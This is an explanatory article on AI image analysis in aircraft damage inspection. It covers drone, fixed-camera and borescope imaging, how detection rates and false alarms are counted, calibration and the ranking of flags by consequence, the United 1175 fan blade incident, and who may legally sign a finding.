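# AI image analysis in aircraft damage inspection: ranking possible damage for the inspector to judge

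## What does an aircraft inspector decide?

AI image analysis in aircraft damage inspection uses software to examine photographs and video of an aircraft and mark places that may be damaged. Drones and fixed cameras supply the images of the outer skin. Images of the inside of an engine come from a borescope, a thin camera probe that a technician feeds through a small port while the engine stays assembled. Each place the software marks is called a flag. A flag shows only possible damage, so a qualified person looks at the place and records whether damage is present and, if so, whether it is within the limits for continued flight. That recorded judgement is called a finding.

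Aircraft crack, corrode and suffer impacts in service, and most of this damage starts small. *Visual Inspection for Aircraft* (1997), an advisory circular from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, gives the main aim of visual inspection as catching defects before they reach a critical size. Inspectors also look for manufacturing errors and re-examine components that already show signs of trouble. The FAA added that many of these jobs have no reliable alternative to visual inspection.

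### From the first look to the decision

*Evaluation of Influence Factors on the Visual Inspection Performance of Aircraft Engine Blades* (Aust, Pons and Mitrovic, 2022) divides an inspection into seven steps, using a borescope inspection as an example. The technician first washes the engine, chooses the probe tip and camera settings, and reads the engine manual. To gain access, the technician removes a plug from the engine, inserts the probe and steers it to a row of blades. For the search, the inspector starts the video recording, sets the engine turning and watches the blades go past. If a blade looks different from a sound one, the inspector stops the rotation and studies it (recognition), then decides whether it is acceptable (judgement). The inspector then saves a still image and writes a report. The inspector repeats this process until every blade has passed the camera, then withdraws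 the probe, refits the plug and moves on to the next stage of the engine.

To judge a mark, the inspector first decides whether it is dirt, a stain, harmless wear or a particular kind of damage. The inspector then measures it and compares the measurement with the limits in the manufacturer's manual. Location can matter as well as size, because a nick that is acceptable near the tip of a blade may be grounds for rejection near the root. The inspector then releases the part, sends it for repair, or refers it to someone with better means of assessing it, such as an engineer with ultrasonic equipment. Rejecting even one blade inside an engine can mean taking the engine apart.

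Searching and noticing are skilled work too. The eye is functionally blind while it moves, so the FAA advises inspectors to move their eyes from target to target instead of sweeping them across an area. Many of the signs they notice are indirect. A wrinkle in the skin may come from a crack underneath it. When passengers still smoked on board, inspectors knew that a nicotine smear on the outside could mean the skin was cracked. Flagging possible damage with software is part of this searching and noticing, and the inspector must still judge a flag before it becomes a finding.

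### How close a look

An airline's maintenance programme sets how closely the inspector must examine each area. The least detailed level of inspection is the walkaround, a check of general condition from the ground, according to *Visual Inspection* (2018), a post on a maintenance blog.

The general visual inspection comes next. It is an examination of an area by eye for obvious damage, failure or irregularity. Lectromec's *Inspectability of EWIS*, an article on aircraft wiring, gives the definition nearly in full. The inspector works from within touching distance unless the task specifies otherwise, in ordinary light such as daylight, hangar lighting or a flashlight. The inspector may need to open panels, use a mirror or climb a stand, and the area should be clean enough that dirt does not hide otherwise obvious problems. The distance requirement matters for drones because a camera several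 metres from the skin is outside touching distance, however sharp its pictures are.

A detailed inspection is an intensive examination of one specific item. Under the definition reproduced by Sassofia (2016), a training company, the inspector uses a direct source of good light and aids such as mirrors and magnifying lenses, and may also have to clean the surface and go through elaborate steps to reach the item. A special detailed inspection uses equipment such as eddy-current probes (which detect cracks through their effect on an electric current in the metal), X-rays, ultrasound or penetrating dye to find damage that sight and touch cannot reveal.

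Borescope inspection is hard to place on this scale because it is named for the instrument, not the thoroughness of the inspection. *General Visual Inspection (GVI)*, a short reference page, classes it as more thorough than a general visual inspection. A borescope still gives a limited view of an engine. In 1997 the FAA described inspections of engines on the wing as only cursory. Borescopes were letting inspectors do more there, but a complete and rigorous inspection meant removing the engine and often dismantling it.

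### What damage looks like in a picture

AviationPros' *Another Look at Visual Inspection* sorts airframe defects into cracks, corrosion and disbonding (the separation of glued layers). It lists nicks, pitting, burning, erosion and cracks among the defects that inspectors find in engines with a borescope. Not all of these defects show up in an ordinary photograph.

Cracks are hard to find in photographs. A photograph can show a crack that reaches the surface if the camera is close and the lighting is good, and such cracks often occur along rows of fasteners. A camera outside the aircraft cannot detect a crack on an inner surface unless the crack has distorted the skin. Inspection requires cleaning, but the FAA warned that abrasive treatment may hide cracks. In the experiment by Aust, Pons and Mitrovic, 50 inspectors, engineers and assembly workers judged images of engine blades. They were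 right about cracked blades only 11% of the time, compared with 85% for blades with coating loss.

Coating loss changes the colour or texture of a surface, which probably explains much of that difference. A nick, a small notch in the edge of a blade, is also easy to see in a photograph taken from a useful angle. Aust, Pons and Mitrovic photographed blades from eight viewpoints. Participants spotted missing edge material 98% to 100% of the time from seven of them, but only 10% of the time from the eighth.

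Shallow dents can be invisible in a photograph, because a dent has no colour of its own and shows only through shading and reflections. In *Comparison of Visual and Visual–Tactile Inspection of Aircraft Engine Blades*, Aust, Mitrovic and Pons (2021) had six people inspect blades on a screen, then in person by eye, and then in person with touch allowed. For dents in the face of the blade, accuracy was 42% on screen, 83% by eye and 100% when touch was allowed. The sample was very small, and for the study's other class of dents, accuracy was slightly higher on screen than by eye. For both classes, accuracy was highest when inspectors could touch the blade, which a photograph doesn't allow.

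Corrosion often shows as chipped or blistered paint, missing rivet heads or a bulge in the skin, all of which a photograph can record. Corrosion between two layers of metal stays hidden until it has grown enough to push them apart. A lightning strike typically leaves burn marks, small pits or melted fastener heads where the current entered and left. A good photograph can show these marks, but a composite panel may have separated layers beneath a modest scorch mark. A camera is least likely to detect disbonding, which the FAA called very difficult to detect by eye because it is usually internal.

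### Misses, false alarms and the detection rate

There are four ways for a report to turn out, whether the report is the inspector's finding or the software's flag.

| | Damage reported | No damage reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Real damage present** | Hit | Miss |
| **No damage that matters** | False alarm | Correct clearance |

The detection rate is the share of real damage that the inspector or the software reports, calculated as hits divided by hits plus misses. It leaves out the bottom row of the table, so a tool that flags every spot on the aircraft has a perfect detection rate but is useless. The detection rate should therefore be reported with the number of false alarms.

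Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a different number and can flatter badly. Suppose an inspector checks 1,000 places, of which 10 have real damage, and reports 12 places, 8 of them rightly. The detection rate is 80%, with 2 misses and 4 false alarms, and accuracy is 99.4%. A second inspector who reports nothing at all scores 99.0% for accuracy and has a detection rate of zero. (The accuracy figures above for single kinds of damage do not have this problem. Every blade in such a group is damaged, so accuracy and detection rate are the same thing.)

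The phrase "that matters" in the table is ambiguous. If software flags a dent that is within limits, the dent is real, but the inspector will rightly pass the part. The flag is a hit if the question is "is there a mark here?" and a false alarm if the question is "is this mark beyond limits?". Claims about a tool's performance mean little unless its makers specify which question they used for scoring.

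### United Airlines flight 1175

An inspector can also see an indication of damage but fail to recognize the damage. On 13 February 2018, a fan blade in the right engine of a United Airlines Boeing 777 broke off near its base while the plane was cruising about 120 miles from Honolulu. Most of the engine's inlet duct and its fan cowls tore away, and the fuselage was left with two small punctures. The crew shut the engine down and landed safely, with no injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Incident Final Report* sets out the causes, and West Hawaii Today (2020) covered its release.

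The blade was hollow titanium, and a fatigue crack had started on the wall of its internal cavity, where no camera outside the blade could have photographed it. Pratt & Whitney, the engine's manufacturer, had a method for finding such cracks called thermal acoustic imaging. A technician drives sound energy into the blade, the two faces of any crack rub together, and the friction produces heat that a thermal sensor picks up at the surface. A computer processes the images and displays them for an inspector to evaluate.

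The method worked twice on this blade. Images from a 2010 overhaul showed a small indication where the crack later ran, and images from July 2015 showed a larger one in the same area. Both times the inspectors attributed the indication to a flaw in the paint used in the process and returned the blade to service. The 2015 record is annotated "paint". The NTSB later described the 2015 indication as rejectable. Inspectors who could not clearly evaluate an indication were supposed to send the blade and its images to a process engineer, who could order ultrasonic or X-ray tests. The inspectors did not do this, presumably because they thought paint explained the indication.

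This counts as a miss in the table. The failure was in identifying the warm spot, which was already on the monitor, so a detection tool that drew a box around it would have added little.

The NTSB traced the wrong evaluation to poor training. About 13 years and over 9,000 blades after introducing the method, Pratt & Whitney still classed it as a new and emerging technology, so the company did not need a formal training and certification programme. The inspector who examined the blade in 2015 had learned the method from his colleague on the other shift. Both men estimated that they had received about 40 hours of on-the-job training, whereas certification in ultrasonic inspection takes 40 hours in a classroom and 1,600 hours of practice. The company once ran a course on thermal imaging but kept both inspectors out of it to work through a backlog of blades.

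The NTSB named a lack of feedback as a contributing cause. When the inspectors rejected a blade, nobody told them afterwards whether it had been cracked. They also saw many false indications. Ghost images appeared on the scans when afternoon sun came through the windows, or when workers from the hot shop floor came into the air-conditioned room to cool off. The NTSB did not blame the ghost images for the reading in 2015, but a person who regularly sees false indications and never learns which of the others were true has very little to calibrate their judgment against.

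Aviation Week's *Fan Blade Fatigue Evidence In United 777 Engine Failure* reports that Pratt & Whitney then reviewed the records of all 9,606 blades it had inspected this way and removed about 300 of the blades. A blade from the same engine family still broke on United flight 328 in 2021, even though someone had re-examined its 2016 images in 2018 because of flight 1175. According to the investigation report on SKYbrary, those images had shown several low-level indications, but the blade stayed in service. Because the indications were faint, it is harder to blame anyone for this case than for the "paint" blade, and both look easier in hindsight than they were.

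### Who may make and sign the finding

The inspector who passed the "paint" blade had been with the company for over 34 years and held an FAA repairman certificate. On paper, he had the kind of qualifications the law requires.

In US law, Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations counts inspection as maintenance. Part 65 covers the certificates of individual mechanics and repairmen. Part 43 (*Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, Rebuilding, and Alteration*, in the government's online eCFR) limits maintenance to holders of these certificates, certificated repair stations, airlines and a few others. An uncertificated worker may help under supervision but may not perform certain inspections, including any after a major repair. Whoever does the work must follow the manufacturer's current manual or another method acceptable to the FAA. For ordinary maintenance, the person approving the work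 signs the record and adds a certificate number. The signature counts as approval for return to service, but only for that work.

In part 145 of the US rules, eCFR's *Inspection personnel requirements* make each repair station responsible for the competence of the people who inspect under its certificate. Under the European Union's similarly named but somewhat different Part-145, the approved maintenance organisation authorises certifying staff, who issue the certificate of release to service on its behalf.

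Airlines have further duties under part 121. The eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations* makes the airline primarily responsible for the airworthiness of its aircraft, even when it hires a contractor. The airline's manual must designate "required inspections", which cover at least the items where bad work could endanger the aircraft, and must give the limits for accepting or rejecting those items. Only a trained, qualified and authorised person may carry out a required inspection, and never on their own work. Except at certificated repair stations abroad, that person must also have an airman certificate, which software cannot hold.

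The manual must also bar anyone from overruling the inspector's decision except a supervisor in the inspection unit or the manager with overall responsibility for both inspection and maintenance. A maintenance manager with no authority over inspection, for example, may not overrule it to get the aircraft back by morning.

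## How does software rank places to look at?

Looking through a full set of aircraft photographs takes a long time. In *Autonomous Drone Assisted Aircraft Inspections*, a thesis based on trials at Boeing, Mighty (2023) expects an inspector to analyse 500 to 1,500 pictures in one inspection. Ranking software turns such a set into a list of places to look at, most urgent first. To do this, it has to find possible damage in each picture, recognize when two pictures show the same mark, work out where the mark is on the aircraft, and score it. A mistake in an early step carries through to the list.

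### Taking the picture

In Mighty's process, the crew checks the hangar for obstacles and adequate lighting, makes a short calibration flight, and selects a task card with a preplanned flight path. The drone photographs the aircraft at set points along the path and sends the pictures to a ground station and to cloud storage for analysis. One trial covering eight task cards took 2.73 hours of flying and produced 335 pictures. One inspector reviewed them in 2.15 hours, or about 23 seconds per picture.

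Instead of drones, some systems use fixed cameras that pan, tilt and zoom. *Automated Multi-Camera Inspection System for Aircraft* (Rice, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of these cameras on the ceiling or walls of a hangar. Once the aircraft has parked, a person picks several points in each camera's live picture and matches them to the same points on a 3D model. The software uses these matches to calculate where each camera is, then plans a series of camera movements that covers the surface. Oh, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *CNN-Based Camera Pose Estimation and Localisation of Scan Images*, put one camera on a mast about 7 m high for use at the airport gate, where many airports prohibit drones.

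Borescope video, recorded while the engine turns, shows each blade in many successive images.

Someone then has to check that the pictures are usable. Mighty wanted the ground station operator to be able to adjust the camera's angle and focus before each shot, to avoid having to fly again. Inspectors in one of Mighty's trials blamed a dirty aircraft for some of their trouble with the photographs, because they couldn't touch a mark to find out whether it would wipe off. Moving shadows and glare from polished metal cause similar problems. A blurred or overexposed picture may produce no flags, just like a picture of undamaged skin, so the software should list it as not inspected instead of clear.

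### How small a mark can a picture show?

Suppose each pixel covers 0.3 mm of aircraft skin. A picture 8,000 pixels wide then spans 2.4 m. A mark 1 mm across is about three pixels wide, which is enough for it to show up as a speck but probably not enough to distinguish a pit from a paint chip or a bit of grit.

A crack 0.05 mm wide is only a sixth of a pixel wide, but it can still show up because a pixel records the average brightness of the patch it covers. A black line across a sixth of a white patch darkens that pixel by about a sixth, so a long crack may appear as a faint grey line. A fine scratch or a hair can produce the same line, and slight blur can erase it.

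The size of a pixel on the skin depends on the camera, the lens and the distance:

pixel size on the skin = pixel size on the sensor × distance ÷ focal length

von der Goltz, in *AI-assisted speed*, an article from the drone inspection company Mainblades, gives typical values. The sensor is 35.7 mm wide and has 9,504 pixels across, so each sensor pixel is about 0.0038 mm wide. With a 50 mm lens at 2.5 m, each pixel covers 0.0038 × 2,500 ÷ 50 = 0.19 mm of skin. This agrees with the company's own figure of 0.2 mm. The company also claims to detect objects as small as 1 to 2 mm, which would cover roughly 5 to 10 pixels, so the claim is at least plausible for marks with good contrast. The 0.05 mm crack is still only about a quarter of a pixel wide. Flying at half the distance would halve the pixel size, but each picture would cover a quarter of the area and the drone would have to take about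 four times as many.

Software loses this resolution if it shrinks the picture before analysing it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) resized their images to 640 by 640 pixels in *Robust Online Aero-Engine Blade Defect Detection via Dual-Alignment Test-Time Adaptation*, a study of detectors for newly made engine blades. If software shrank the 8,000-pixel picture to a width of 640, each pixel would cover 3.75 mm and the 1 mm mark would be lost. Developers can instead cut the picture into 640-pixel tiles. Thirteen tiles would span its width, each showing about 19 cm of skin, but a long shallow dent may then run through several tiles without standing out in any of them.

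### Finding possible damage

Most published detectors learn from photographs in which people have drawn a box around each dent, crack or patch of rust and named the type of damage. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predicted boxes come close to the human ones. For a new photograph, the model outputs boxes, each with a damage type and a score. Some developers trace outlines instead of boxes because a box around a diagonal scratch contains mostly undamaged skin. Tracing takes longer, but it lets software measure the shape of the damage.

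The main difficulty is collecting enough images of damage. In *J-DDL*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2025) built a damage detector for fighter aircraft from 8,091 images covering 11 types of damage. They made some of the images by adding damage to photographs of undamaged aircraft skin, but tested the detector only on real photographs. They warn that the artificial images may not reproduce real lighting and surface texture, and that rare types such as bird strikes had far fewer examples than peeling paint. Rice and colleagues had only 157 training images of cracks from a commercial aircraft.

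A model trained on labelled damage also depends on the conditions in its training pictures. Wang and colleagues found that blade detectors did worse when the lighting, viewpoint or background changed. They propose to keep adjusting the detector while it is in use, partly by treating its most confident boxes as if a person had drawn them. This is awkward for aviation, because by the end of a shift the detector differs slightly from the one that was tested.

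Software can also compare a new picture with an earlier picture of the same place and flag whatever has changed. This needs no library of damage, but it does need a good earlier picture of the same aircraft and careful alignment, since a small shift makes every rivet look like a change. Mighty considered this method but chose a trained detector, partly because maintenance schedules made it hard to photograph the same aircraft repeatedly. Comparison can also miss a crack that was already present in the earlier picture.

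Anomaly detection uses a large collection of pictures of sound surfaces instead of a single earlier picture. The model learns how rivets, seams and paint normally vary, and the software flags anything outside that range. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier blade detector trained without any defective samples. The method is attractive for damage too rare to photograph in quantity. However, a repair patch or a new airline logo is also unusual and may score higher than a hairline crack. The basic method doesn't identify the type of damage either, which makes it difficult to judge how serious a flagged area might be.

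Koschlik, Rauscher and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins for Aircraft Structural Inspections*, had promising results detecting dents in ordinary photographs when the lighting brought out the contours of the surface, although their software sometimes flagged an irregular reflection as a dent. These results suggest that *Visual-based automated aircraft inspections for 3d skin damage*, a doctoral thesis from Cranfield University, goes too far in stating that single cameras cannot detect dents.

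A 3D scanner avoids the problem by measuring the shape directly, recording the positions of many points on the surface as a point cloud. Koschlik and colleagues scanned part of a Boeing 737 wing in the laboratory and reduced the scan to a million points. They divided it into overlapping strips, fitted a slightly curved surface to each, and picked out the points that lay well away from the fitted surface. They then grouped neighbouring points to find the three major dents and measure the length, width and depth of each. The calculation took a few seconds. Repair manuals require these three measurements, and a single photograph can't reliably provide the depth.

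The fitted surfaces didn't always follow the true curve of the wing, which introduced errors. When the team ran commercial software on a more precise scan, the software also listed a joint between two sheets of skin as a defect, so a person still had to sort the results. *Advanced Diagnostics of Aircraft Structures Using Automated Non-Invasive Imaging Techniques* (Bardis, Avdelidis and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the 3D model from overlapping photographs, which is cheaper than laser scanning. The proposed system would also use a thermal camera, which can detect some damage just below the surface.

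Vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together, are the newest option. A user can describe the damage in words instead of collecting labelled examples. So far the results for inspection are weak. Rice and colleagues tried OpenAI's GPT-4o on missing screws, cracks and open latches, and their own purpose-built models did better on all three. *InspectVLM* (2025) compared one model trained for several inspection tasks with separate single-task models, and called the combined approach "unreliable in practice". In a test on wind turbine blades, *Seeing the Unseen* (2025) found that a model given no examples of the task reported structural damage too often, including on healthy blades. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these comparisons are weak evidence about the best current models.

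Vision-language models may be more useful for describing damage than for finding it. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Understanding Current Damage and Scoring Priority* (2026) presents one that was given extra training so it could describe damage in the vocabulary of Japanese infrastructure inspection. This training requires pictures with good written descriptions, but not labeled boxes.

### One mark, one place

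Neighbouring photographs overlap so that no part of the surface is missed. Oh and colleagues aimed for an overlap of at least 15%. A dent in the overlap appears in both photographs and would be listed twice, so software usually converts both sightings to positions on the aircraft and merges them if they are close enough and look alike. Large areas of damage also need merging within a single picture. In Mighty's test, the model marked 50 grid squares with high confidence, but these belonged to only 28 separate findings, because a patch of worn paint could spread over several squares.

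Merging can cause an inspector to miss a crack. If two cracks start at neighbouring fasteners and the software combines them into one flag, the inspector may look at one and consider the flag dealt with. Keeping every original picture attached to the merged flag is safer.

For engine blades, repeated sightings also help test whether a mark is real. *Method and Computer Program Product for Automated Defect Detection During Borescoping* (2022), a patent application, describes tracking a possible defect from one video image to the next. The software keeps the mark if it moves at the same speed and in the same direction as the blade for a set distance. It drops reflections and specks on the lens because they don't move with the blade. The application calls any mark that passes this test "an actual defect", which is too strong because dirt stuck to a blade would also pass.

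The flag then needs a location that a mechanic can find. On a fuselage, this is usually a frame and a stringer. Frames are the numbered hoops that give the fuselage its shape, and stringers are the stiffeners that run lengthwise between them. Huang and colleagues locate the damage by projecting a laser-scanned point cloud into the photograph and selecting the points that land inside the damage box. Oh and colleagues instead estimate the camera's position and direction from one wide picture, then calculate where each zoomed-in picture is centred on a 3D model of the aircraft.

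In tests beside real aircraft, Oh and colleagues estimated the camera's position and direction with typical (root-mean-square) errors of 0.24 m and 2°. At a distance of 10 m, a 2° error moves the aim by about 0.35 m. The frames of an Airbus A320 are about 0.53 m apart, so an error of this size can put a mark on the wrong frame, and a zoomed-in picture of plain skin often contains nothing that would reveal the mistake.

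On an engine, the software gives the location of possible damage as a blade number. *Automatic Borescope Damage Assessments for Gas Turbine Blades via Deep Learning* (2021) proposed outlining every blade separately and following it through the video, so that each damaged area can be matched to a particular blade. Blades often have no visible marking of their own, so the software counts them from an arbitrary first blade. The user guide to Waygate Technologies' *Blade Counter (v2.1)* lists several things that can cause a miscount: turning the engine too fast, moving the probe too much, or serious damage to the edge of a blade, which is also something the inspector is looking for. Baker Hughes (2024) describes linking the borescope to the motor that turns the engine, which allows automatic numbering. If the count is off by one, an inspector who goes back to check a flag will see the adjacent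 blade instead.

### What a score means

Detectors usually give each flag a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance of damage only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80 out of every 100 flags with that score turn out to be real damage.

To check calibration, developers compare scores with what inspectors found. If inspectors confirm only 60 of 100 flags that scored about 0.9, the model is overconfident, and developers can correct its 0.9 to 0.6. They also have to specify whether a dent within limits counts as real damage. They can use the same check on a percentage that a vision-language model writes in its answer.

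Calibration can fail when the software moves from a test set to a hangar. Suppose half of the skin patches in the test set are damaged, and a score of 0.9 is nine times as common among damaged patches as among sound ones. A patch with this score then has a 90% chance of being damaged, so the score is correct as a probability. If only 1 in 100 patches in the hangar is damaged, the odds of damage before looking are 1 to 99. Multiplying by nine gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a chance of about 8%. The model still gives the same picture a score of 0.9, which is now far too high as a probability.

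The threshold is the score above which the software shows a flag. Mighty's display hid scores under 50%, coloured those from 51% to 75% yellow, and coloured higher ones red. An inspector using it can't tell a square that scored 49% from one that scored 2%. Wang and colleagues used a stricter filter to choose boxes for retraining. A box had to score above 0.25, and the model's uncertainty had to be less than half the maximum for both the defect type and the box's edges.

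Lowering the threshold can reduce misses but add false alarms, and raising it can do the reverse. Suppose the software scores a real dent 0.9, a smear of dirt 0.7 and a real crack 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, it shows the dent and the dirt but misses the crack. At 0.3, it shows all three, including the false alarm. At 0.8, it leaves out the dirt but still misses the crack. No single threshold separates the real damage from the dirt here, so choosing one means deciding whether a miss or a false alarm is worse.

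### Putting the flags in order

The simplest list puts the highest score first. That gives the inspector the flags most likely to be real, which may not be the ones most worth looking at. An alternative is to multiply the probability of each kind of damage by a number for how bad it would be to miss it. Here are three invented flags, assuming calibrated scores:

| Flag | Probability | Consequence | Probability × consequence | Order by probability | Order by product |
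|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint chip | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 3 |
| Lightning mark | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Possible crack at a door corner | 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

The order reverses, and the possible crack at the door corner now ranks above the paint chip. The crack probably isn't there, but stress concentrates at door corners, and an inspector can check for it in a few minutes. The paint chip can wait, even though it is almost certainly there.

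Applying a threshold too early can hide serious damage. In the table, a cut-off at 0.5 would remove the crack before the multiplication, leaving the lightning mark at the top of the list. One solution is to set a threshold for each type of damage according to its consequence. If the effort of checking a flag is rated 0.5 on the same scale, a flag is worth showing when its product exceeds 0.5. The threshold before multiplication is then 0.5 for paint chips, 0.05 for lightning marks and 0.01 for cracks at door corners.

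People have to choose the consequence weights, because they can't be worked out from the image. Von der Goltz says Mainblades uses severity, among other things, to hide insignificant results, but doesn't explain who sets it. The aircraft manufacturer is the natural source, since its engineers know which parts carry the load and write the damage limits. An airline's engineering department could then adjust the weights for its own fleet and routes. A software company can suggest values, but it shouldn't decide alone how much worse it is to miss a crack than a paint chip.

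Wrong weights produce a wrong order with no visible sign of the error. The crack falls below the lightning mark if its weight is set under 30. At a weight of 20 instead of 50, for example, its product drops from 10 to 4. Poor calibration can also cause a wrong order. Even with a weight of 50, the crack falls below the lightning mark if its probability is under 0.12. If every weight is set high, doubtful flags fill the top of the list, and the inspector reaches the important ones late, when they are already tired.

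Mistakes about the type of damage also affect the ranking. Suppose the model gives a thin line a 0.7 chance of being a scratch, a 0.2 chance of being a crack and a 0.1 chance of being nothing. Software that keeps only the most likely label treats the line as a scratch and scores it 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Software that adds up all the possibilities scores it 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 10.7, which puts it at the top of the list above. The weight also depends on location, so placing a mark on the wrong frame can lower its rank as well as send the mechanic to the wrong spot.

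### What the inspector gets to see

Rice and colleagues display flags on a 3D model of the aircraft, where the user can choose which types of defect to review, watch the live cameras and open earlier scans. A good display lets the inspector move easily from a flag to the original picture, and then to the aircraft. Mighty laid a grid over each photograph to encourage inspectors to search all of it, but the grid and its percentages sometimes covered the small damage they were looking for.

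The more important choice is what happens to the pictures without flags. Suppose the software flags something in 60 of Mighty's 335 photographs:

| Use of the software | What the inspector sees | Damage in an unflagged picture |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | All 335, with the most pressing first | The inspector can still find it, probably late in the review |
| Marking | All 335 in the usual order, with boxes or colours on 60 | The inspector can still find it, but nothing points to it |
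| Filtering | Only the 60 | Nobody sees it in the pictures |

Mighty's process used marking, and people looked at every photograph before the review ended, so the 50% cut-off hid some marks but no photographs. Von der Goltz describes something closer to filtering, in which the software removes insignificant findings and the operator "only needs to verify the AI suggestions". This saves far more time, but the inspection will miss any damage the software misses unless someone examines the same area another way.

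A tool can combine these uses. The borescope patent application describes filtering out flagged marks that don't move with the blade, but an inspector can still use the blade numbers to turn the engine back to any blade and look at it on live video. Ranking can also turn into filtering without any change to the software. If the list contains 335 pictures and the inspector only has time for 100, the inspector won't see the other 235.

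## What does the software miss, and what does it flag by mistake?

Whether an inspector can safely leave a picture unopened depends on how much damage the software misses. In recent tests, detectors missed a lot. Huang and colleagues tested J-DDL, their detector for fighter aircraft, on real photographs and scored each of its 11 types of damage separately:

| Damage | Detection rate | Precision | Average precision |
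|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning strike | 100.0% | 45.5% | 99.5% |
| Missing fastener | 80.6% | 62.6% | 82.1% |
| Rivet damage | 65.1% | 73.2% | 71.6% |
| Rust | 67.2% | 63.2% | 69.1% |
| Hail damage | 59.1% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Wrinkle | 67.2% | 56.5% | 62.7% |
| Bird strike | 59.7% | 56.2% | 61.3% |
| Dent | 63.2% | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Paint peeling | 62.2% | 24.5% | 56.0% |
| Crack | 59.5% | 51.8% | 53.6% |
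| Scratch | 40.0% | 18.4% | 39.5% |

Precision is the share of flags that are real damage. Average precision describes the whole ranking. To calculate it, testers sort the flags from the highest score to the lowest, work out the detection rate and precision after each flag, plot one against the other and measure the area under the curve. It reaches 100% only if the software finds all the damage and scores every real flag above every false one. A flag usually counts as real if the area its box shares with a human-drawn box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together.

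J-DDL missed about 40% of the cracks, and nearly half of its crack flags were false. It missed 60% of the scratches, and more than four out of five of its scratch flags were false. It probably did worse on scratches than on missing fasteners in large part because a scratch can have any length or direction and looks much like a seam or a reflection, while a missing fastener leaves a hole of a known size in a predictable place.

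The lightning results show that a ranking can be better than the threshold applied to it. More than half of the lightning flags were false, but an average precision of 99.5% means that nearly all the real strikes scored above the false ones, so an inspector working down the list would have reached the strikes first. However, the test set may have contained very few strikes. Huang and colleagues don't give its size, and five strikes and six false flags would produce exactly these percentages.

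### Damage that doesn't show in the picture

Huang and colleagues say the major limitation of their system is that some defects are too slight for even a person to recognize in the images. A sharper camera would help with some of these, but not with a fatigue crack that has closed. Flight loads pull a crack open, and once the aircraft is parked, its faces may press together again and leave no dark line to photograph.

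Damage below the surface, like the hidden crack in the fan blade on United flight 1175, may not change how the outside looks in a photograph. When it doesn't, training the software further won't help it detect the damage.

These misses don't appear in most test scores either. People usually label damage by looking at the photographs, so they can't mark damage the photographs don't show. Suppose a panel has ten cracks, the person labelling it can see six, and the software finds five of those six. The software scores 83%, although it found only half of the cracks. If a picture contains only a hidden crack and the software doesn't flag it, the test counts that as a correct clearance. J-DDL's detection rate of 59.5% for cracks is therefore best understood as a share of the cracks that someone could see in a photograph. To measure the share of all cracks, testers would first have to examine the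 aircraft by another method, such as eddy current, and score the software against those results.

### Light, angle and the edge of the picture

The software also misses damage that a better photograph would show. Wang and colleagues tested this on newly made engine blades. They trained seven standard detectors on photographs taken under one set of conditions, then tested them on photographs taken under the same conditions and under different ones. Average precision was 87% to 92% under the same conditions. It fell by 4 to 7 percentage points when the background changed, 9 to 18 when the viewpoint changed, and 14 to 22 when the lighting changed. In a second set of photographs, where the viewpoint and lighting changed together, it fell by roughly 16 to 26 points.

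In the examples Wang and colleagues show, new lighting mostly made the detector miss defects it would otherwise have marked. The blades were on an inspection rig, where someone can control the lamps. A technician steering a borescope through an engine has much less control over the light or the angle, so the detector could well miss more defects there.

Lighting can also bring out damage. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is the final report of MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning for aviation. Outside contractors, including Airbus Protect, wrote it for EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and it doesn't state the agency's official position. One of the project's test cases was an Airbus detector for dents and lightning strikes. The team divided the dents into those visible in ordinary light and those visible only under an LED lamp.

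The detector did better on the lamp-lit dents, with an average precision of 69%, compared with 55% for the others. The contractors explain that the lamp's beam changes shape where it falls on a dent, which gives the software a clear pattern to recognize. This suggests that adding a lamp to the drone may help an airline as much as a newer detection model would, at least for dents.

The position of damage within a picture can also matter. In *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection*, Aust and Pons (2022) tested a commercial AI prototype on borescope images of compressor blades. The prototype had particular trouble with poorly lit blades, and it seemed to find damage more easily in the centre of an image than in the corners. Whether the damage was on the front or back edge of the blade made little difference. Aust and Pons couldn't see how the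 prototype worked, so they couldn't say why the corners were difficult. It may be because the corners of a wide-angle image are often darker and less sharp.

Overlapping photographs reduce this problem on a fuselage, because a mark in the corner of one picture will often be nearer the middle of the next. Borescope video has the same advantage, as the blade turns past the camera. At 30 to 60 images per blade, the software has many chances to find a nick, but they aren't independent, because a nick in deep shadow in one image is likely to be in shadow in the next. Each additional image can also produce a false alarm.

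### Dirt, paint and repairs

Dirt was the main cause of false alarms in another of Aust and Pons's tests. They had written a conventional image-processing program that traced a blade's outline and compared it with that of an undamaged blade. A crust of deposits along the edge changes the outline, as a dent does, so the program flagged it.

The AI prototype also flagged harmless deposits. Aust and Pons regard this as an error on the side of caution, since the developers had trained the prototype to flag anything unusual and leave the judgement to the inspector. However, the prototype also missed serious damage that stood out from the blade as clearly as the deposits it flagged, which weakens that defence.

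If a person labels a speck of dust as a pit in the training images, the model learns to flag dust. *Efficiency-Aware Computational Intelligence for Resource-Constrained Manufacturing Toward Edge-Ready Deployment* (2025) describes a slow but sensible precaution for engine blades. The researchers photographed each blade in 12 sections, then compared every image with the same section of the real blade to make sure that a supposed defect wasn't removable debris. This is practical when the blade is on a bench, but much harder with thousands of archive photographs of aircraft that have since gone back into service.

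Paint causes both missed damage and false flags. J-DDL detected 62% of the peeling paint, about the same as for dents, but three out of four of its paint flags were false. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the subtle and varied appearance of peeling paint. Peeling paint was one of the most common types in their collection, so a shortage of examples was not the cause. EASA's report lists differences in paint, colour and brightness among the main obstacles for any system used across a fleet.

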